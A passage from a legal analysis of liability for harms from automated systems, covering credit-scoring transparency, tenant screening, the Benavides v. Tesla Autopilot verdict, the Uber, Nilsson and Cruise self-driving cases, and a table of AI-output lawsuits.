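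A company that relies on trade secrecy must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. A country's law cannot exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule, as Austria's did. This seems a sensible compromise, although it can be very slow. The Court of Justice's answer came more than five years after the first Austrian court ruled in CK's favour.

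An explanation of this kind is good for finding mistakes but less useful for finding discrimination. If CK learned that a different address would have helped her, she still could not tell whether the formula was using addresses as a stand-in for ethnicity without someone comparing many people's scores. It would be different if the explanation showed that she would have passed had she been a man. This is plausible, because the expert's examples of the data involved included her sex and date of birth.

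### What a rejected applicant can find out and obtain

An American tenant can ask the screening company for her file without suing. This can be very useful when the problem is a wrong or outdated record, as it might have been for the Arroyos. But the company need not disclose how it turns those records into a score. To learn that, she normally has to sue and reach discovery, where the court may order her lawyers to keep the formula confidential.

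She also has to show that the score disadvantages a protected group, which CK and OQ did not have to show. But a successful suit can bring compensation and change the treatment of people who never complained. The SafeRent settlement did both, at least for voucher holders. She can also sue the landlord, who cannot avoid liability on the ground that another company supplied the score. Arroyo settled with WinnResidential before she sued CoreLogic.

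A European applicant gets an explanation and a chance to contest the score, which is more than Louis got from either company. But even if the agency corrects the score, no lender has to give her a loan. The GDPR allows compensation for violations, though neither judgment awarded any. An agency could also answer thousands of individual requests without changing a formula that treats a whole group badly. Europeans can bring discrimination claims too, and an explanation may give them the evidence to start one.

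The scores have changed only in some respects. In the US, the clearest changes concern vouchers. Like SafeRent, the rental platform Tenant Turner agreed to change how it treats voucher holders, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Fair Housing Organizations and Tenant Turner Reach Agreement* (2026). The Second Circuit's ruling puts no pressure on SafeRent to change CrimSAFE. SCHUFA announced in 2025 that it would introduce a simpler score, based on 12 criteria, that consumers could check themselves. The Court of Justice had not ordered this, so it is hard to say how much OQ's case contributed.

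## Benavides v. Tesla: dividing fault between driver and manufacturer

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla argued, much as SafeRent had in the Second Circuit, that someone else's decision came between its software and the harm, but under tort law the jury could divide the blame. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67 percent responsible for a fatal crash and Tesla 33 percent, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed, and as of early December 2026 no argument or decision was known.

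### The crash on Card Sound Road

George McGee bought a 2019 Tesla Model S partly to help with his 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo, Florida. On the night of 25 April 2019, he was a few miles from home on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road, with Tesla's Autopilot on. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes what happened next, and the parties did not dispute most of it.

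Autopilot limited its cruise control to 45 mph on that kind of road. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. The display showed a warning that the cruise control would no longer brake, but the car kept steering itself. About a minute later, he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-intersection with a stop sign and a flashing red light. A Chevrolet Tahoe was parked beyond the intersection, and Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were beside it.

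The car's software detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm about them and did not apply the emergency brakes. Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 150 feet away. The Model S hit the side of the Tahoe and pushed it into the couple. Benavides died and Angulo suffered serious injuries.

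McGee told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and had not been looking. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds of travel at 62 mph.

### A system that steers but does not drive

Autopilot combined a cruise control, which kept a set speed and a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. The Society of Automotive Engineers, whose scale the industry uses, classes this combination as Level 2. A Level 2 system assists a driver, who must watch the road and be ready to brake or steer at any moment. Cars meant to drive without a human, which the next section covers, also watch the road. McGee knew that his car could not stop for a stop sign by itself.

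The owner's manual restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads "with a fully attentive driver", but Tesla let drivers switch it on elsewhere, including on Card Sound Road.

The car checked that drivers were paying attention by sensing whether their hands were on the wheel. A driver who ignored too many warnings got a "strikeout", which disabled Autosteer for the rest of the drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, many of them less than ten minutes apart. He had found that he could get Autosteer back by pulling over and shifting into Park and then back into Drive. On the night of the crash, he already had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not retrain him or significantly restrict his use of the feature.

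### Three alleged defects

Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla and, separately, McGee, who settled (Fortune, 2025). Tesla asked for summary judgment on everything. In June 2025 Bloom dismissed the claims of manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation, but let a jury decide two strict liability claims, for defective design and failure to warn, and whether Tesla owed punitive damages. The plaintiffs criticised three parts of the design.

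The plaintiffs said Tesla should have used "geofencing" to disable Autopilot outside approved roads, as Cadillac already did with Super Cruise. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for, but Tesla did not respond. In its motion after the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that more than 70 models on sale in 2019 had driver assistance and only the Cadillac had geofencing. It said the Cadillac was a different kind of product because Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel and therefore needed carefully mapped roads.

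**How Tesla monitored drivers.** The plaintiffs' experts said that Autopilot did not keep drivers engaged and that Tesla should have suspended repeat offenders. One expert, Alan Moore, proposed disabling Autosteer for a week after three forced disengagements. The plaintiffs also relied on NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, which later found a "mismatch" between Autopilot's weak checks on drivers and its considerable control of the car. Tesla answered that NHTSA reached this view five years after the crash, and that only four car models in 2019 used cameras to watch the driver.

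The plaintiffs argued that if the software had detected the Tahoe, it should have warned McGee or stopped the car. Tesla said the detection came from a "shadow mode" that gathered data for future features and could not operate the brakes. Emergency braking in 2019 reacted only to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, because braking for objects elsewhere would have produced false alarms and rear-end collisions.

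The braking theory seems much the weakest of the three. Tesla says it challenged the plaintiffs in its opening statement to name a car that would have stopped, and that they never did. The monitoring theory is the strongest. Tesla already counted strikeouts and could already lock a driver out, so a longer lockout mainly required changing the rule. Tesla's evidence that the car detected McGee's hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds also helps the plaintiffs, because he was looking at the floor for part of that time and detecting his hands did not reveal it.

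### Whether the driver was the only cause

Tesla's main defence was that McGee alone caused the crash. He was speeding, was holding down the accelerator, and knew he was responsible for stopping at the sign. The plaintiffs' own experts agreed that an attentive driver would have avoided the Tahoe. Moore conceded that people run that stop sign without Autopilot. Mary Cummings, the other expert, conceded that she could only speculate about whether McGee would have handled his phone in an ordinary car, and that no study showed Tesla drivers reaching for dropped objects more often.

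Bloom wrote in the summary judgment order that Florida law, like California law, allows a crash to have more than one cause. A manufacturer must also guard against foreseeable careless use. McGee had testified that he expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car, and both experts thought the design had made him complacent. A jury could therefore find that Tesla had contributed substantially to the crash.

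The evidence on this point was thin but probably sufficient. In a car without Autosteer, a driver who looks at the floor for several seconds soon drifts out of the lane, which gives him a reason to look up, and Autosteer removes that reason. But nobody can show what McGee would have done that night, and Tesla was right that geofencing would not have stopped him from speeding or dropping his phone. It is similarly uncertain whether a long suspension from Autopilot would have prevented the crash. Cummings thought the rules Tesla introduced in a later recall would "probably" have locked McGee out of Autopilot that day, but he would still have had his phone.

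The Second Circuit's first-step rule from the CrimSAFE case would have been much harder for the plaintiffs to satisfy, because McGee's driving came between Tesla's design and the crash. Under Florida tort law, the issue is instead whether his carelessness was foreseeable, and Tesla had notice from 23 recorded strikeouts.

### Warnings nobody read and claims nobody heard

The obvious weakness in the failure-to-warn claim was that McGee had never read the manual. In Florida that usually defeats the claim, because a better warning in the same place would have gone unread too. The exception is when the manufacturer's own failure kept the user from reading the warning. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reported that Bloom let the claim continue partly because the risks might be hard to find in a manual that drivers had to read on the car's touchscreen.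 After the trial, Tesla made the good point that McGee had testified he never read the paper manuals for his other cars either.

Tesla also argued that it had no duty to warn of an obvious danger, and that every driver knows to watch the road. Bloom agreed that a known risk needs no warning, citing the month-old order in *Garcia*, but she thought the relevant question was whether it was obvious that a driver could not rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision. The name "Autopilot" suggested that a driver could, as did much of what Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had told the public.

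Tesla had claimed in a video that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". In September 2016, Musk said the car's radar would detect anything dense in its path, whether a truck crossing the road or "an alien spaceship", and start braking. Two days before the crash, he said driver monitoring would not help much once the system was far more reliable than a human.

There was no evidence that McGee had seen the video or heard any of Musk's statements, and he did not think Musk had influenced his purchase. That lack of reliance would be a serious problem for a misrepresentation claim, but it matters less for a design claim under the consumer-expectation test, which doesn't depend on what McGee himself had heard. Musk's remark about the radar especially weakens Tesla's argument that no consumer in 2019 could have expected the car to brake for the side of a parked vehicle.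 Tesla describes his statements as mostly predictions about future cars, which is fair for some of them but not for the radar remark.

The evidence that drivers were actually confused was weaker. In a survey Tesla had commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 percent, thought the car could drive itself. Bloom considered that number significant, but 93 percent did not make the mistake.

The marketing evidence probably hurt Tesla most on punitive damages. WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, attributes the size of the award to the power of such evidence to inflame jurors.

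### The dispute over crash data

The video showing what the software had detected came from the Model S's data, and without that video the plaintiffs would have had little basis for their braking theory. They also accused Tesla of hiding or destroying data after the crash. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that suggestions of deleted data came up at the trial.

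According to Tesla, Bloom had found before the trial that the company had not withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith and that the plaintiffs had suffered no prejudice. Three witnesses nevertheless testified only about the data. Bloom then ruled that the issue was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue in closing that Tesla's handling of the data showed "consciousness of guilt". Tesla says this entitles it to a new trial. The complaint has some force, because strict liability depends on the car as Tesla sold it, and what Tesla did with data afterwards is weak evidence that the design was defective. The plaintiffs' argument is that a company that conceals data probably believes the data would hurt it, but that inference is much weaker if there was no bad faith.

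### From $129 million to $243 million

The jury valued the losses of Benavides's family at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million, according to Singleton Schreiber, the plaintiffs' law firm. Neither victim was at fault, so comparative fault determined only how much of those losses Tesla had to pay.

| | Compensation | Tesla's 33% | McGee's 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides's family | $59 million | $19.47 million | $39.53 million |
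| Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million | $46.90 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.57 million | $86.43 million |

Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share, so the plaintiffs can't collect McGee's $86.43 million from Tesla. They get from him only what he agreed to pay in his settlement. In a state that makes each wrongdoer liable for the whole loss, Tesla could have owed the full $129 million.

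The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, all against Tesla, bringing the total to $242.57 million. Punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of that amount.

Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*. The refusal now looks like a costly mistake, but it may prove to have been right if the appeals court upholds the compensatory damages and removes the punitive damages, because Tesla would then owe $42.57 million plus interest.

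### A duty to add features other cars lacked

Judge Bloom denied Tesla's requests for judgment in its favour, a new trial or a smaller award. Insurance Journal reported in February 2026 that she thought the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama (No. 26-10858). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending, with no entries after the July briefs.

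The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), joined by three other trade groups, argues that the verdict creates a duty to install features that were not standard when Tesla built the car. Florida law tells juries to judge a design by the state of the art at the time of manufacture. The brief argues that jurors in 2025 had spent years among cars with driver-facing cameras and could easily forget that such cameras were rare in 2019. The Chamber also points out that nobody claims every car needs geofencing. The plaintiffs demanded it of the Model S only because the car had Autopilot, so Tesla might have avoided liability by offering no driver assistance at all, and carmakers may conclude that they should do the same.

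The warning about hindsight is reasonable, but it fits the braking theory well and the other theories less well. The Florida statute refers to the state of "scientific and technical knowledge", not to what most companies sold. One Cadillac with geofencing is good evidence that geofencing was possible, though not that it was industry custom. If custom were decisive, an industry could also set its own legal standard. Goldman raised that objection to the comparison that helped OpenAI in *Walters*.

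The argument about perverse incentives depends on what kind of feature Autopilot is. The Chamber compares it to a seat belt, which might also embolden a reckless driver. But Autopilot, unlike a seat belt, takes over some of the driver's work, and the plaintiffs argued that a company that gives people a reason to stop watching the road should take reasonable steps to keep them watching. They told the trial court they were not asking for a perfect car, only for a "far less deadly one". Even so, a jury that punishes a carmaker for a system that prevents more crashes than it causes would make the roads more dangerous. Tesla had published figures to support its claim of a large safety benefit, but drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, so a simple comparison with all driving is weak evidence of that benefit.

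Tesla's best chance of a new trial may be a procedural argument. Tesla argues that the jury did not specify which theory it accepted, and it cites Eleventh Circuit decisions ordering a new trial if any one of several theories is unsupported by the evidence. If the judges think no jury could have accepted the braking theory, Tesla could get a new trial even if the monitoring theory was sound.

### Whether Tesla deserved punishment

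Punitive damages in Florida require clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. In product cases, the state's Supreme Court has required a reckless disregard for life equivalent to manslaughter. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, argues that any one of three facts rules this out: Tesla complied with industry standards, it took steps to reduce misuse, and the jury assigned most of the fault to someone else.

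Tesla's best authority is *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision of a Florida appeals court. Jeremy Banner died in March 2019 when his Model 3, with Autopilot on, drove under a truck crossing the road. Insurance Journal's *Judge Finds Evidence That Tesla, Musk Knew About Autopilot Defect* (2023) reports that a trial judge let his family seek punitive damages in November 2023 after finding "reasonable evidence" that Musk and other managers knew the system was defective. The appeals court reversed that ruling. It reasoned that Autopilot was state of the art and met all industry and regulatory standards, and that Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse.

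Federal courts applying Florida law must normally follow a decision like *Banner* unless they have good reason to think the state's Supreme Court would disagree. *Banner* is also hard for the plaintiffs to overcome, because the court held that the evidence was too weak even to put the punitive damages claim before a jury. The plaintiffs could argue that their case differs because Tesla had a detailed record of McGee's misuse and because bystanders, unlike drivers, never receive the warnings. Those differences are real, but neither is obviously large enough to raise Tesla's conduct from ordinary product liability to something like manslaughter. The punitive award is therefore the part of the judgment most likely to be overturned.

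If the judges decide that Tesla deserved some punishment, they will have to consider how much. Florida caps punitive damages in most cases at three times the compensatory damages. The dispute is over whether to multiply the whole $129 million or only Tesla's share of it:

| Limit on punitive damages | Punitive damages | Tesla's total bill |
|---|---|---|
| Three times all compensation ($387 million), so no reduction | $200 million | $242.57 million |
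| Three times Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | $0 | $42.57 million |

Bloom used the whole $129 million. The Chamber objects that a company 1 percent at fault for a $1 million loss could then owe $3 million in punitive damages on top of $10,000 in compensation. It relies on a 2023 Florida Supreme Court decision that measured a tobacco company's punitive damages against its reduced share. The plaintiffs can reply that the cap refers to the damages "awarded to each claimant", and that a company's conduct is no less dangerous because a driver was careless too. According to Michigan Public (2025), the two sides also agreed before trial to limit punitive damages to a multiple of compensation, and they disagree about that limit in the same way. The outlet's figure of $172 million for Tesla's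 reading corresponds to the second row of the table, with Tesla's share rounded up to $43 million.

The third row reflects the US Constitution's limits on punitive damages. The Supreme Court has suggested that when compensation is substantial, punitive damages should perhaps not exceed it. Courts also compare the award with the civil penalties for similar conduct. Tesla cites a maximum of $21,000 per vehicle, which makes the $200 million punitive award look excessive. But the same statute allows up to $105 million for a related series of violations, and Tesla sold the same design to many people.

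Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Florida is supporting Tesla in a case about a death on a Florida road while suing OpenAI over the dangers of ChatGPT.

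### The juries that sided with Tesla

*Benavides* produced the first federal jury verdict over a fatal Autopilot crash. Two state juries in California had already found for Tesla in Autopilot cases in 2023.

In *Hsu*, decided in Los Angeles that April, Justine Hsu said her Model S had swerved into a median on a city street while Autopilot was on. Tesla answered that it had told drivers in the manual not to use Autopilot on city streets, and the jury awarded her nothing. In *Molander*, decided in Riverside County that October, a Model 3 left a highway at about 65 mph and hit a palm tree. The crash killed the owner, Micah Lee, and seriously injured his two passengers. The plaintiffs blamed a malfunction. Tesla said Lee had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on. The jury found no manufacturing defect.

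The difference owes more to the plaintiffs' theories than to the law, since California also allows strict liability for defective designs and also divides fault. In *Molander*, the plaintiffs had to prove that the car did something it was not designed to do. In *Benavides*, the manufacturing claim was no longer in the case by trial, so the plaintiffs could accept that Autopilot had worked as intended and argue that the design itself was defective. They also used Tesla's defence in *Hsu* against it, asking why drivers could switch Autopilot on in places where Tesla knew the roads were unsuitable for it.

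The facts also favored the plaintiffs more than in the earlier cases. Nobody disputed that Autopilot was on until just before the impact, and Tesla's own records documented McGee's habits. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes *Benavides* as the first of these cases in which the victim was a third party. Jurors might have blamed Hsu for not watching the road, but they could not blame a couple standing beside a parked car for that. Because there are only three verdicts and none of the juries gave reasons, we cannot tell which of these differences mattered most.

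Tesla has since settled other suits before a jury could hear them. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reported one such deal in September 2026. The case appears to be *Mendoza*, over a Model S that hit a parked fire engine in California in February 2023, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), says the terms are confidential. It also says that in May 2025 the judge dismissed a claim that Tesla concealed the system's limits but let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation continue, based partly on Musk's statements. A driver's family can allege that he believed the marketing, whereas Benavides and Angulo had bought nothing from Tesla. The same report mentions a June 2026 settlement over the death of a pedestrian who, like Benavides, had never agreed to any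 of Tesla's warnings. That case involved Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system, which also needed a supervising driver despite its name.

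## Self-driving cars: the Uber, Nilsson and Cruise cases

Tesla could tell juries that a person was supposed to be driving. Uber, General Motors and GM's subsidiary Cruise could make that argument less easily, because they were operating cars meant to drive themselves. When those cars hurt people, the companies settled before any court decided who was liable. As of early December 2026, no court was known to have entered judgment against an operator of driverless cars over a crash.

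### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car had been approaching at about 44 mph and hit her at 39 mph. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

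Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The radar detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away, but the software kept reclassifying her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
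| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Staying still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the system discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

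The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in that situation, because the company worried that false alarms would cause needless hard braking. Vasquez got no alert during that second. Once the second had passed, the system would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether. It was too late for that, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

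The police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. At that rate it would have needed about 68 feet to stop, and it was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the system recognised the emergency. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so without the delay the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes weren't designed to prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg crossing the road with its own system on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Because Volvo's system was already in the car, it was an unusually good candidate for a feasible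 alternative in a design defect claim.

### Who settled and who was convicted

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within 11 days of the crash. Vanian (2018), in *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*, reports that the family's lawyer said only that "the matter has been resolved". The settlement came 20 months before the NTSB published its findings. Those findings would have had limited use in court, because federal law bars the board's reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. Plaintiffs can use the investigators' factual records, but they have to pay their own experts to draw conclusions from them.

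In March 2019 a prosecutor in neighbouring Yavapai County found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She handled the case because the local prosecutor's office had taken part in a safety campaign with Uber. Jones Day (2019) notes that her office did not explain the decision. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor quoted in Wamsley's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*, warned that the decision did not exonerate Uber and gave little indication of developers' civil liability.

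Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to the Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023). Authorities said she had been watching *The Voice* on her phone. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided between these accounts or considered how much Uber had contributed to the crash.

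### Does blame fall on the nearest human?

A year and a half before the charge, Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish used the Tempe crash as an illustration, but her main examples are the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, whose control room gave them misleading information, and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, who had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected.

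The criminal case fits her prediction well. Prosecutors charged the lowest-ranking person involved and nobody who had designed the system or decided how to staff it. Yet Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one in autumn 2017. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the video, even though those checks had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy in under a year. Vasquez had driven the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB describes her long distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works.

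But Elish defines a moral crumple zone as blame misplaced on someone who had limited control, and Vasquez had more control than the pilots or the plant operators. She could have braked at any time and had no confusing instruments to interpret. In a police test at the same hour four nights later, an officer driving the SUV could see a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. During the trip, Vasquez had looked down for about a third of the time the SUV was moving.

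*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, asks whether anyone in the Uber safety driver's situation could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. Nobody could have done much in the last 0.2 seconds before impact, but her job was to watch the road before that. The defence would do better to ask whether Uber could reasonably expect one person to stay alert for hours while the car did almost everything.

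Vasquez deserved some of the blame, but it is hard to justify convicting only her. The civil side fits Elish's argument much less well, since Uber settled with the family. Elish says she is writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Civil claimants also have a practical reason to sue the company rather than the operator, who usually can't pay.

### A car accused of driving negligently

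Oscar Nilsson's case could have clarified what legal standard a self-driving car itself must meet. On 7 December 2017, he was riding his motorcycle behind a self-driving Chevrolet Bolt on Oak Street in San Francisco. The Bolt began moving into the lane on its left, and Nilsson started to pass it. He alleged that it then "suddenly veered back" into his lane and knocked him down (Cook, 2018, *GM sued by motorcyclist injured in crash involving self-driving car*). He sued General Motors in federal court in January 2018. Courthouse News' *Self-Driving Injury* described the suit as possibly the first of its kind.

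GM agreed that the Bolt had abandoned its lane change, because the gap was closing. But it told California's motor vehicle department that Nilsson had been riding between two lanes, moved into the centre lane and glanced off the side of the car. Jalopnik's *Motorcyclist Sues GM Over Crash With Self-Driving Chevy Bolt* reported that the police put him at fault for passing on the right. A GM employee behind the wheel had tried to steer away, but did so too late.

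Nilsson pleaded that the car itself had driven negligently, rather than blaming that employee or alleging that the software was defective. A car is not a legal person and cannot owe anyone a duty, so the claim is best read as shorthand for a rule that the company must answer for the car's driving as if a person had done it. GM denied negligence but accepted in its answer that the Bolt had to use reasonable care. The two sides settled in mid-2018 on undisclosed terms before the judge had to decide whether the theory was sound, and GM's concession does not bind anyone in later cases.

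### A reasonable driver or a defective design

Under Nilsson's theory, a jury would have decided whether a careful driver who had started to leave a lane would have checked it again before moving back. Jurors could have relied on the car's video, the traffic rules and the witnesses, much as they do in any collision case. They could also have reduced Nilsson's damages for passing on the right.

To prove a design defect, Nilsson would have needed to know why the Bolt moved back. Perhaps its sensors failed to detect him, or they detected him but the planning software gave too little weight to a motorcycle in a lane the car had only half left. His experts would have needed the logs and probably the source code, and would then have had to show that a different design would have avoided the collision without causing other crashes. He sued for over $75,000, according to Popular Science's *A motorcyclist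 is suing GM after crashing into its self-driving car*, but that is only the minimum for this kind of federal suit. Unless his losses were much larger, the experts could have cost more than he stood to win.

The driver standard also treats victims alike whether a human or software was driving, and a company should not gain a legal advantage by replacing a human driver with software. In September 2026 an arbitrator held Uber vicariously liable, meaning responsible for someone else's wrong, for a human driver's negligence. Fortune's *Arbitrator says Uber was 'vicariously liable' for a driver’s negligence* (2026) reports that $40 million went to the parents of a 23-year-old woman who died after her driver pulled over beside a California highway. If software had been driving, there would have been no negligent driver, and without Nilsson's theory the parents would probably have had to prove a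 defect.

The main objection to the driver standard is that a fleet could be much safer than human drivers overall and still make odd mistakes that no human would. The company pays for each of those mistakes under the driver standard, but may not under a risk-benefit test, because the design prevents more harm than it causes. I think the driver standard is still better, since a company whose cars crash less often will also have fewer claims to pay. It is less clear which driver the car should be compared with. A person can't see in the dark with lidar, so a human standard may be too low for a car that can. Uber's system detected Herzberg in plenty of time, and a jury should not excuse it merely because some careful drivers might have seen her late.

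### The pedestrian under the Cruise car

By 2023 Cruise was carrying passengers in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat. On 2 October that year, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street there, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the impact for a side collision and, as programmed, pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

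The reasonable-driver standard is easy to apply to the second half of that sequence. Exponent, an engineering firm that took part in a review Cruise commissioned, concluded that an attentive human would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking. The first half is harder to judge because the woman landed in front of the car with very little warning.

At trial, Cruise would have argued that the driver who fled caused most of the pedestrian's injuries. In California, winning that argument would have reduced what Cruise owed for pain and suffering, but each defendant is liable for all the medical bills and lost earnings. With the other driver missing, Cruise could have had to pay those in full. It settled with her, reportedly for between $8 million and $12 million.

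Cruise got into more trouble over what it told regulators. The day after the crash, its staff met officials and played video of it, but a poor internet connection interrupted the video and the staff did not mention the dragging. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about it. On 24 October, three weeks after the crash, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, citing danger to the public and misrepresentations about safety. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days later.

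Three penalties for incomplete disclosure followed in 2024. Cruise paid $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to the federal regulator NHTSA. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which it admitted giving NHTSA a false report. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, far less than the reported settlement. Losing its permits cost Cruise much more than either the penalties or the settlement.

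The department could move so quickly because Cruise needed its permission to operate. The department did not have to prove that a defect had caused an injury or wait for anyone to sue. Arizona's governor had suspended Uber's testing even faster, eight days after Herzberg's death.

### Why there are still no judgments

Waymo and Tesla now carry passengers in robotaxis, and regulators are still acting ahead of the courts. In January 2026 the NTSB was investigating Waymo cars that had illegally passed school buses. That September, *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute* (Hall, 2026) reported that a California court had overturned an interim injunction against overnight work at Waymo's charging sites. The ruling did not involve a crash, and Santa Monica's nuisance case is still heading towards trial.

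The cars' recordings probably explain part of the shortage of judgments. When video shows clearly what happened, both sides can estimate what a jury would do, and a trial mostly adds cost. An operator with thousands of cars also has more to lose than one injured person, because an unfavourable ruling would affect its later cases and discovery could expose its software. It can settle generously when it expects to lose and go to trial only when it expects to win. Any judgments may therefore come mostly from cases that favour operators, and the case law would then make driverless cars look safer than they are.

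A quick settlement may well be the best result for the injured person, but it deprives other people of a rule they could have relied on, and often of the evidence too. Much of what the public knows about the Tempe crash comes from the NTSB, and much of what it knows about the Cruise crash comes from regulators and the company's own review, which Cruise published under heavy pressure. Nilsson's crash was too minor for an investigation on that scale. The public has never learned whether the Bolt failed to detect him or detected him and moved back anyway, and the next motorcyclist with the same complaint would have to start over.

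## What the rulings share, where they differ, and what statutes changed

Courts have issued few final judgments in any kind of case over AI outputs, including those about driverless cars. The table is current as of early December 2026. "Both" means the defendant developed and deployed the system.

| Case | Harm | Defendant | Doctrine | Stage reached | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Overpaid fare | Deployer | Negligent misrepresentation | Final tribunal decision | Customer won C$812.02 |
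| Munich publishers v. Google | False accusations | Both | Interference with business reputation | Interim order | Mostly granted; Google announced an appeal |
| Consumer association v. Aesthetify | False claim about doctors' training | Deployer | Misleading advertising | Judgment after a full hearing | Association won; not final in June 2026 |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | False accusation | Both | Defamation | Summary judgment | OpenAI won |
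| *Starbuck v. Google* | False accusations | Both | Defamation | Motion to dismiss denied | Pending |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Suicide | Both, plus a supplier | Product liability, negligence, consumer law | Motion to dismiss mostly denied | Settled |
| ChatGPT suits | Suicides, killings, delusions | Both | Product liability, negligence | No ruling on the merits | Pending |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Rejected job applications | Developer | Disparate impact, agency | Motion to dismiss partly denied; age collective preliminarily certified | Pending |
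| *Louis v. SafeRent* | Refused apartment | Developer and landlord | Disparate impact | Motion to dismiss partly denied | Settled for $2.275 million |
| *CFHC v. CoreLogic* | Delayed apartment | Developer | Housing discrimination | Appeal after a trial without a jury | CoreLogic won |
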